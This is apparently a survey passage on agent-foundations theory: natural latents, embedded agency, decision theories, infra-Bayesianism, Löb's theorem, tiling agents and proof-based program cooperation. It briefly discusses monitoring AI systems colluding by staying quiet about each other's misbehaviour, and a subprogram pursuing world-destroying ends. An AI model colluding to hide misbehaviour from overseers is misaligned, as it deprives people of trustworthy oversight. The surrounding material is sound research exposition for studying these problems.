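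Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which individual concepts would survive translation. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know the latent variable, X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
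- **Redundancy:** we can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Suppose a coin with an unknown bias is tossed 1,000 times in the morning and 1,000 times in the afternoon. Many heads in the morning would lead us to expect many in the afternoon, but only because they are evidence about the bias. If we know the bias, the morning's tosses don't help us predict the afternoon's, so the bias meets the mediation condition. It also comes close to meeting the redundancy condition, because either batch alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about 3 percentage points. With only ten tosses in each batch, the estimate could easily be wrong by 30 points, and redundancy would fail.

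Other ways of describing the coin meet only one of the conditions:

| Latent variable | Mediation | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| the coin's bias | yes | approximately |
| the odds of heads against tails | yes | approximately |
| the bias and the result of the first morning toss | yes | no, the afternoon doesn't reveal that toss |
| whether the coin favours heads | no, the size of the bias still links the batches | yes, unless the coin is nearly fair |

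An agent that thinks in terms of bias can easily translate for one that thinks in terms of odds, since a bias of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. Wentworth and Lorell prove that translation is always possible for natural latent variables. Suppose Alice's variable A meets the mediation condition, so the two batches of data are independent once we fix A. Suppose Bob's variable B meets the redundancy condition, so we can calculate B from either batch and always get the same answer. Two independent quantities can only agree every time if neither varies, so B can't vary once A is fixed, which means A determines B. If both variables meet both conditions, the same argument shows that B determines A. The result holds approximately when the conditions do. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that translation isn't guaranteed for a concept that doesn't meet the conditions.

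Wentworth and Lorell also give an example of a process with fast and slow parts. Imagine a gas molecule in a box with two chambers joined by a tiny hole. Within a minute the molecule could be anywhere in its chamber, but it takes days to pass through the hole. If we observe its position now and again in an hour, we can infer its chamber from either position, and once we know the chamber, the two positions are nearly independent. So the chamber is approximately a natural latent variable. They suggest that people use words for things like this, which would explain how we learn one another's words. A scientist could also use such variables to make an old theory easier to translate into a later one.

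Wentworth and Lorell also give two reasons to expect AI systems to use natural latent variables. A natural latent variable contains the least information of any variable that meets the mediation condition, so it should suit a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information of any variable that meets the redundancy condition, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. Both reasons are plausible, but Wentworth and Lorell present them as intuitions and don't prove that training will produce such a system.

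The theorem is hard to apply to a real AI for several other reasons. Some parts of the world have no natural latent variable. Suppose two fair coins land the same way up 90% of the time. Anything we could work out with certainty from either coin alone would have to be the same for all four possible results, so it couldn't explain why the coins usually match. If we drop the requirement of certainty and use the first coin's result as the latent variable, we still lack about half a bit of information about it after seeing the second coin. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions about the same observations. A person and an AI trained on most of the internet disagree about many things, and a more capable AI may have concepts for patterns that people have never noticed. Finally, even if we know that a translation exists, we still don't know where to find the concept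 among a network's billions of weights.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation approaches the same question by looking at how an agent organises its information. Suppose you wrote everything you know about a set of observations on separate notes, and labelled each note with the observations it helps to explain. The goal is to be able to look up any group of observations while reading as little as possible. For the coin, you would put the bias on a note labelled with both batches, and the remaining details of each batch on a note of its own. If you instead copied the bias onto each batch's own note, anyone looking up the whole day would have to read it twice.

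Eisenstat's main results show that if two people's notes are both almost perfectly efficient, their contents approximately correspond. The theory can handle many observations at once, with some concepts shared by all of them and others by only a few, whereas a natural latent variable has to be recoverable from each part of what it explains. But perfectly efficient notes aren't always possible. For the results to apply to an agent, something must also lead it to organise its knowledge efficiently, and nobody has shown that training a neural network does this.

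## Agents that are part of the world they reason about

Most of the theorems so far assume that the agent is outside the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when the agent is part of that world.

They contrast two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold every game he might be playing in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Garrabrant's four headings for MIRI's research each correspond to one of her problems:

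- **Decision theory:** no clean boundary separates Emmy from her surroundings. Her action is one more fact about the world, so it isn't clear how to compare it with actions she won't take.
- **Embedded world-models:** Emmy is smaller than the world, so she can't store even one complete description of it. Such a description would also have to include her own mind.
- **Robust delegation:** Emmy can alter herself or build a smarter successor, and she needs some reason to believe that the result will still pursue her goals.
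- **Subsystem alignment:** Emmy consists of parts, and a part may pursue other ends. If she sets up a subprogram to raise money for saving the world, it may propose plans that raise money and destroy the world.

### A program that takes $5 instead of $10

Suppose a program can take either $5 or $10, and its only goal is money. It has its own source code and the code of its universe, which simply pays out whatever the program takes. The program decides by searching for proofs of statements of this form:

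If the program takes the 5, it gets x dollars, and if it takes the 10, it gets y dollars.

If it finds a proof of such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. This looks safe, but Demski and Garrabrant show that the program always takes the 5 if it searches for long enough. The trouble comes from the statement "if the program takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets $0":

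1. If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the 5.
2. It would then get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true.
3. The second half would be true as well. In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program wouldn't have taken the 10.
4. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true.

The program can prove all of this, so by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can also prove the statement itself. It then finds the proof and takes the 5, and more computing time doesn't correct the mistake.

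Demski and Garrabrant use the example to show that we don't have a good account of what it means to consider an action one won't take, not to warn that a future AI will lose $5 in this way. Conditional probability doesn't provide such an account, because the probability of getting $10 if the program takes the 10 is P(takes the 10 and gets $10) / P(takes the 10), which is 0/0 for a program certain to take the 5.

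A small chance of hardware failure makes the division possible, but the answer can be silly. Suppose an agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be malfunctioning at the time, so it always goes left, even if the path on the right is better.

One can also make the agent try each action at random occasionally, at moments it can't predict. It will then learn that taking the 10 gets it $10. But an action taken as a rare experiment can have different results from the same action taken reliably. Suppose an employer who can read applicants' source code is hiring a security guard. The employer might overlook a theft that happens only as a rare random experiment, but wouldn't hire an agent that steals as a policy. An agent that learned only from its experiments could wrongly conclude that a policy of stealing would benefit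 it.

From outside, we can replace the agent in the universe's code with 5 or 10 and run the rest. This gives the right answer here, but it can fail if the rest of the universe contains a copy of the agent or a good prediction of what it will do.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes, and is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes.

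Causal decision theory compares the effects of each action. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that it contains the million, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so a causal agent takes both.

In evidential decision theory, an action's expected value also depends on what the action reveals. An agent that takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while an agent that takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. So an evidential agent takes one box. Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

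Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third approach. They treat the agent's choice as the output of a function, which the predictor must also have worked out, at least roughly, to make an accurate prediction. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result if the function gave that output everywhere it is worked out. If the output is "one box", the prediction is very likely to be "one box" too, so the agent takes one box. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. For example, neither of two pocket calculators causes the other's answer, but if 6 × 7 were 43, both would show 43.

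Two other problems separate the theories. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign that it has the lesion. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing by paying, so causal and evidential agents wouldn't pay. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert.

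| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | takes both boxes | takes one box | takes one box |
| Smoking lesion | smokes | refuses | smokes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | wouldn't pay, stays in the desert | wouldn't pay, stays in the desert | pays, gets a lift |

### Objections to functional decision theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes an agent that must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box, and would have put nothing in the left box after predicting the opposite. The agent knows all this from a note. Functional decision theory recommends taking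 the left box. MacAskill thinks an agent that knows exactly what each action will lead to should choose the action with the better result.

Defenders reply that we should compare policies. An agent with a policy of taking the left box would almost never find a bomb in it, and would save $100 the rest of the time. Demski and Garrabrant give another example. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob thinks high and low are equally likely. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever her card is high. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while hiding every card costs 25 cents.

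MacAskill can accept that being the kind of agent that follows such a policy is sometimes beneficial, and still deny that taking the bomb is rational once the agent has seen it. The two sides mostly agree about which agents do better on average, but disagree about whether a theory of rational choice should assess policies or single actions. An AI's designer has to choose its policy in advance, so the designer can use the theory without settling this dispute.

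In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So the theory recommends having a child, although he already exists and nothing he does can change that. A defender can answer that the policy made his life possible, but Schwarz doesn't think this gives the man a reason to make himself miserable now.

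MacAskill's other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that the theory depends on whether two physical processes compute the same function, and there may be no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it computes the same function as ours depends on how we read its display. Applying the theory also requires working out what would happen if a function had an output that it doesn't have, which is the same unsolved question that causes the five-and-ten problem.

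Choosing a policy in advance also requires an agent to foresee every situation it might face. An embedded agent can't do this, because it will encounter possibilities it had never considered.

### When none of the hypotheses is true

Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or that it lands heads 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails would be an ordinary result, but it would put the odds in favour of 75% at 3¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. If tails later take a similar lead, the agent will become just as certain of 25%, and it can keep switching like this forever.

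One guarantee for Bayesian prediction still holds without realisability. If the prior gives a hypothesis probability w, the agent's total error, measured by the logarithm of the probabilities it gave to what happened, will exceed that hypothesis's error by at most ln(1/w). For the coin, this bound is only 0.69. But predicting about as well as the better of two bad hypotheses is not much use, and the guarantee covers only predictions, not actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realisability.

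When several agents learn about one another, realisability can be impossible to satisfy. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If both players use a strategy outside the class, each faces an opponent they had ruled out.

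### Beliefs as sets of probabilities

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't describe their whole environment but can learn some of its properties. For example, an agent's hypothesis might be only that every other bit in a sequence is 0. This hypothesis corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are always 0. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) calls such a set a credal set if it is closed and convex, meaning that it contains its limit points and every mixture of its members.

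The agent values each action by its lowest expected utility over all the distributions in the set K, and chooses the action for which this is highest:

best action = the a that maximises min E_P[u(a)] over all P in K.

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. It can choose 0.45 for certain or a bet that pays 1 on heads. The bet might be worth only 0.4, so the agent takes the sure 0.45. A Bayesian who thought every chance in the range equally likely would value the bet at 0.55 and accept it.

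If the agent is also offered a bet that pays 1 on tails, that bet might be worth only 0.3. Neither bet beats the sure 0.45 by itself. But if the agent tosses its own fair coin to choose between the two bets, it has a 50% chance of winning whatever the first coin's bias is. Its expected payoff is then 0.5, so it should do this rather than take the sure 0.45.

People often avoid unknown odds in a similar way. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, while another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet on the second urn less than the same bet on the first, whichever colour it pays on. No single probability of drawing red can explain this, because a low chance of red would mean a high chance of black.

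### Updating without abandoning a plan

A learning agent needs more than a set of distributions. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel (writing as Diffractor) gives an example with a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees how the coin lands and says "heads" or "tails". In the matching environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the reversing environment, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

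If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" can only help. The expected rewards before the toss then depend on what the agent plans to say if the coin lands heads:

| Plan if the coin lands heads | Matching environment | Reversing environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

So the best plan is always to say "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember how much it would have received in each environment if the coin had landed tails. Infra-Bayesian beliefs therefore include an extra number with each distribution to record this.

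The theory can also handle Newcomb's problem, using what Appel and Kosoy call the Nirvana trick. They include a separate environment for each prediction, and give the agent an infinite reward if it proves the prediction wrong. An agent that takes one box gets $1 million if the prediction was right and an infinite reward if it was wrong, so its worst case is $1 million. The worst case for taking both boxes is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Appel later wrote that the trick, which looks contrived, follows naturally from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

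In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on a choice between two levers. One lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In a risky world, the better lever also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as possible without assigning them probabilities, while the Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky.

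| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protected it from a badly wrong prior but hurt its performance when the world was nearly always safe. A Bayesian agent with the right prior did as well in the first case and much better in the second. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret also grew in proportion to time, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate the kind of learning the theory is meant to achieve.

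### What the regret bounds prove

Kosoy's thesis studies a repeated game. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every action, and one hypothesis is true. In every round, the learner chooses an action and an adversary chooses any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. Let V be the most that the learner could guarantee itself per round if it knew the true hypothesis. Its regret after T rounds is

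R = T × V − expected total reward.

In one of Kosoy's examples, an algorithm sets the traffic lights in a town where people drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is stable, but the split between the two destinations changes unpredictably and may depend on the lights. The algorithm can learn the total without learning to predict the split. Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T if each hypothesis consists of suitable linear constraints on the average outcome. Ignoring constants, the regret per round is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

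*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to many more problems, including tasks with several steps. For T attempts at a task with H steps, S states and A actions, they proved a regret bound of roughly H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one with a similar bound exists. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) covers prediction with hypotheses that allow several answers. Over N rounds, the lowest achievable number of mistakes is roughly constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

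Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that achieves √T regret and runs in polynomial time. The set of actions and the set of outcomes must each be a ball, such as a disc or a solid sphere, and the rewards and constraints must be linear. The algorithm repeats the action that looks best under an optimistic estimate until the average outcome is too far from those the estimate allows, and then revises the estimate.

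Small changes to this problem make it NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. For example, if the outcomes form a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of results, then finding the best action is NP-hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also describe a problem where finding the best action is easy but learning is still hard.

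Low regret doesn't always mean high reward. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, an agent that keeps taking the sure 0.45 misses out on an average of 0.25 per round. Yet it has no regret if its only true hypothesis is that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The guarantee improves if the agent also considers a narrower hypothesis that is true. For example, if one true hypothesis is that the chance is at least 0.6, an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses must average about 0.6 or more.

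So infra-Bayesianism only weakens the realisability assumption. One of the hypotheses must still be true, but it can leave most of the world undescribed. These regret bounds also assume either that the same actions remain available with the same sets of possible outcomes in every round, or that each attempt at a task starts afresh, so they don't cover a mistake that permanently removes the agent's options.

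### Deriving the boundary and the order of time

Infra-Bayesianism still starts with an agent that has actions and observations. In 2020, Garrabrant used Cartesian frames to try to define these in terms of something more basic. A frame is a table with a row for each way the agent could be, a column for each way the environment could be, and the resulting world in each cell.

| Agent | Rain | Sun |
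|---|---|---|
| always carries an umbrella | rain, umbrella | sun, umbrella |
| never carries one | rain, no umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| carries one only in rain | rain, umbrella | sun, no umbrella |
| carries one only in sun | rain, no umbrella | sun, umbrella |

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because one row guarantees an umbrella in every column and another rules it out. It can observe the rain, because for any two rows there is a row that matches the first when it rains and the second when it is sunny. If we delete the last two rows, the agent can no longer observe the rain. We can also draw different frames for the same set of worlds, treating a person, a team or a single hand as the agent, but the theory doesn't determine which boundary is right.

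Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) are a way to work out the order of events. Each possible world is a combination of independent factors, as a square on a chessboard is a combination of a row and a column. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Variable X comes before variable Y if X's history is part, but not all, of Y's.

Suppose someone sends a bit X down a noisy line and the bit Y arrives. X is 1 in 30% of cases, and the line flips 10% of bits at random. Let Z be whether the line flipped the bit. The line flips sent 0s and sent 1s at the same rate, but about 21% of the 1s that arrive are wrong, compared with 5% of the 0s. So Z is independent of X but not of Y.

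If this independence isn't a coincidence, the histories of X and Z have no factors in common. We can work out X from Y and Z, so every factor in X's history must belong to the history of Y or Z. None belongs to Z's, so they all belong to Y's. By the same argument, the factors in Z's history also belong to Y's, so Y's history is larger than X's and X comes first. This method doesn't require knowing when anything happened, but it does need exact independence, which is hard to establish from a limited amount of real data.

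### Embedded versions of AIXI

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world, so it doesn't try to predict them. The most direct way to embed it is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the whole history of actions and observations. The agent then predicts its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this variant joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but hadn't proved it. The paper proves some of the expected failures and some positive results.

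*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also uses agents that predict themselves, and applies the idea to groups. An agent that is uncertain about its own program can treat its choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy, cooperating is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. These agents reason much as agents do in evidential decision theory, so they could make the same mistakes, such as refusing to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. If an agent becomes certain that it will take one action, it again cannot use conditional probability to evaluate the others.

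## Reasoning about unproved statements, successors and other programs

Löb's theorem is why Demski and Garrabrant's program takes $5 instead of $10. The theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor, and it lets two programs cooperate even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since we can encode proofs as numbers, it can also prove things about its own proofs. Let S be Peano arithmetic or a system that extends it. We write S ⊢ φ when S proves the statement φ, and □φ for the statement, in the language of S, that such a proof exists. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that

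if S ⊢ (□φ → φ), then S ⊢ φ.

In words, if S can prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", it can also prove φ.

To see why this is surprising, let φ be "0 = 1". Arithmetic presumably never proves this, so the statement "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is true because its condition is false. But if S could prove that statement, by Löb's theorem it could also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent S can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This special case of Löb's theorem is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

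The proof uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which logicians can construct so that S proves it equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ".

1. If S proves ψ, it can check that proof, so it can also prove that ψ is provable. From these two facts it can prove φ.
2. S can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves "if ψ is provable, then φ is provable".
3. We assumed that S proves "if φ is provable, then φ". Together with step 2, this gives "if ψ is provable, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ. So S proves ψ.
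4. By step 1, S proves φ.

Logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard ones become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

### Why an agent can't simply trust its successor

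In a 2013 paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied what this means for an AI that builds other AIs. Yudkowsky announced the paper in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. A "tiling" agent approves building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose a robot runs a nuclear reactor, and takes an action only after proving in S that the action is safe. It would like to hand over to a faster robot that follows the same rule and uses the same S. The first robot can read its successor's code, so it might reason like this:

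1. The successor will take an action only if it has proved in S that the action is safe.
2. Whatever S proves about the safety of an action is true.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The first robot can't prove the second step. For each action, it would need to prove "if S proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can do that only for actions it can already prove safe. It could prove in advance that every action the successor might take is safe, but it would then have to do all of the successor's thinking itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could trust a successor without predicting what it would do, since there is little point in building a smarter successor otherwise.

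In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver explains why delegating is harder than accepting a single result. An agent that delegates has to affirm in advance that every judgement the other agent might make will be correct. An AI that rewrites its own code has the same problem, and it can't even affirm that its reasoning was sound before the change.

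### Partial ways round the obstacle

One simple remedy is to give the first robot a stronger proof system. Let S₁ be S plus the assumption that whatever S proves is true, let S₂ be S₁ plus the assumption that whatever S₁ proves is true, and so on. A robot that uses S₁ can approve a successor that uses S. But each successor has to use a weaker system than the robot that built it, whereas we would expect an AI that improves itself to become better at reasoning. A robot that starts with S₁₀ can have ten generations of successors, and the last one can't approve another.

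Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next. According to Weaver, no agent's proving power in these sequences ever falls below a level chosen at the start. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff say in their abstract that these technical methods only partially address the underlying puzzles.

Too much trust can also cause problems. Yudkowsky imagined an agent whose goal is that someone eventually presses a button. Each day it can press the button or leave the job to the next day's agent. If every agent can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, every agent can leave the job to the next one, and nobody ever presses the button.

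Weaver mentions that a designer could also forbid the AI to change certain parts of its code. This avoids the problem for those parts but limits how much the AI can improve.

Another approach is to stop requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. In its definition, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance.

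The argument begins with an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. If the environment rewards only outward behaviour, then for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and does just as well. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent settles everything in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee.

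An agent that chooses its action separately for each observation can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability p, then green is worth 10p dollars on average and red is worth 5(1 − p). It therefore chooses red if p is below 1/3, and it may do this both times and get $5 instead of $10.

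An agent with this weakness has a reason to modify itself. To prove that an agent won't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues assume that it never faces such a problem. They admit that the agent's trust in itself then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They also try some weaker assumptions, but describe all their results as preliminary.

### How two FairBots cooperate

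The theorem that prevents one agent from trusting another can also help two programs cooperate. Suppose each player in a prisoner's dilemma is a program that can read the other's code. An early solution, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so adding a comment to one copy's code makes both defect. FairBot avoids this by cooperating if it finds a proof, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate.

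Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but the reason isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives the proof that they cooperate, crediting it to Vladimir Slepnev. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does.

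1. From the programs' code, Peano arithmetic proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. It follows that (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. A proof of "A and B" gives a proof of each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other cooperates. The two programs don't even have to use the same proof system.

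The result depends on FairBot looking for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, by the same argument with cooperation and defection swapped.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would gain more by defecting. Barász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

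For the second condition, PrudentBot uses a stronger proof system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it never finds a proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic can't prove.

### Programs that stop searching

FairBot may search forever, so it can't be used as it stands. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a version, FairBotₖ, that considers only proofs of up to about k characters and defects if it finds none. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do when k is very large, and at first all of them wrongly expected that neither program would find a proof and both would defect.

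Critch's version of Löb's theorem applies to a statement p(k) that depends on a number k. Let □ₙ mean "provable in at most n characters", and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Then for some threshold K,

if S ⊢ (for all k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k)), then S ⊢ (for all k > K, p(k)).

If p(k) is the statement that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, the theorem implies that they cooperate whenever k is above the threshold. Critch proves a similar result for any two programs that cooperate once they find a short enough proof of their opponent's cooperation. The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Levine lists finding it for a particular proof system as an open problem, and also asks whether it grows only polynomially with the length of the programs.

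Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, chose a specific proof system and formalised the theory in the proof checker Lean, in about 159,000 lines that were mostly the work of AI agents. They found that an example in an earlier paper was wrong, and they settled the open question of what FairBotₖ does against a CupodBot with the same limit:

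1. The proof system treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. If we swap them throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length.
2. The same swap turns FairBotₖ into CupodBot and CupodBot into FairBotₖ.
3. So when these two play each other, they must take opposite actions.
4. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It must therefore defect, while CupodBot cooperates.

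Other pairings are still open because it can be hard to prove that a search will fail. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is CupodBot, and otherwise cooperates. This program always cooperates with FairBotₖ. But FairBotₖ cooperates in return only if it can prove this in at most k characters, which means proving that another search of the same size will fail. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists.

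Cooperation between programs isn't always good for people. If one AI system's job is to report another's misbehaviour, the two might both do better by keeping quiet. Duclaux and colleagues therefore examined what happens when programs know less about each other. They proved that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, then the stable outcomes when each player uses a single program are the same as those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect.

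They also simulated populations of eight kinds of program, in which the more successful kinds became more common. When programs could read each other's code, every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. Cooperation generally fell as the programs received less information. The exact results depend on which programs they included. With ten kinds instead of eight, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation.

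### Running the other program

A program can also predict its opponent by running it. If two programs do this to each other, the first runs the second, which runs the first again, and so on without end. Levine describes a solution that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer have studied, in which a program occasionally acts without running its opponent.

Suppose a program cooperates immediately 5% of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. If it plays a copy of itself, each run has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain lasts 20 runs on average. The program cooperates in the last run, and each earlier run copies the move from the next one, so both players cooperate.

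Suppose each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. A program that always defects against the simulator gets an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, so it would do better to cooperate and get 2. Unlike FairBot, the simulator sometimes cooperates with a defector, but it needs no proofs, and supporters of this approach consider it more robust.

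### Prices for unproved statements

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence before it has a proof. Ordinary probability theory can't provide this. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, so the laws of probability require a perfect Bayesian to be equally sure of both, even if it has never calculated the digit. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) proves that no program can compute a probability function for the sentences of arithmetic that respects all their logical consequences.

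*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner will buy or sell shares at the price Pₙ(φ). Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

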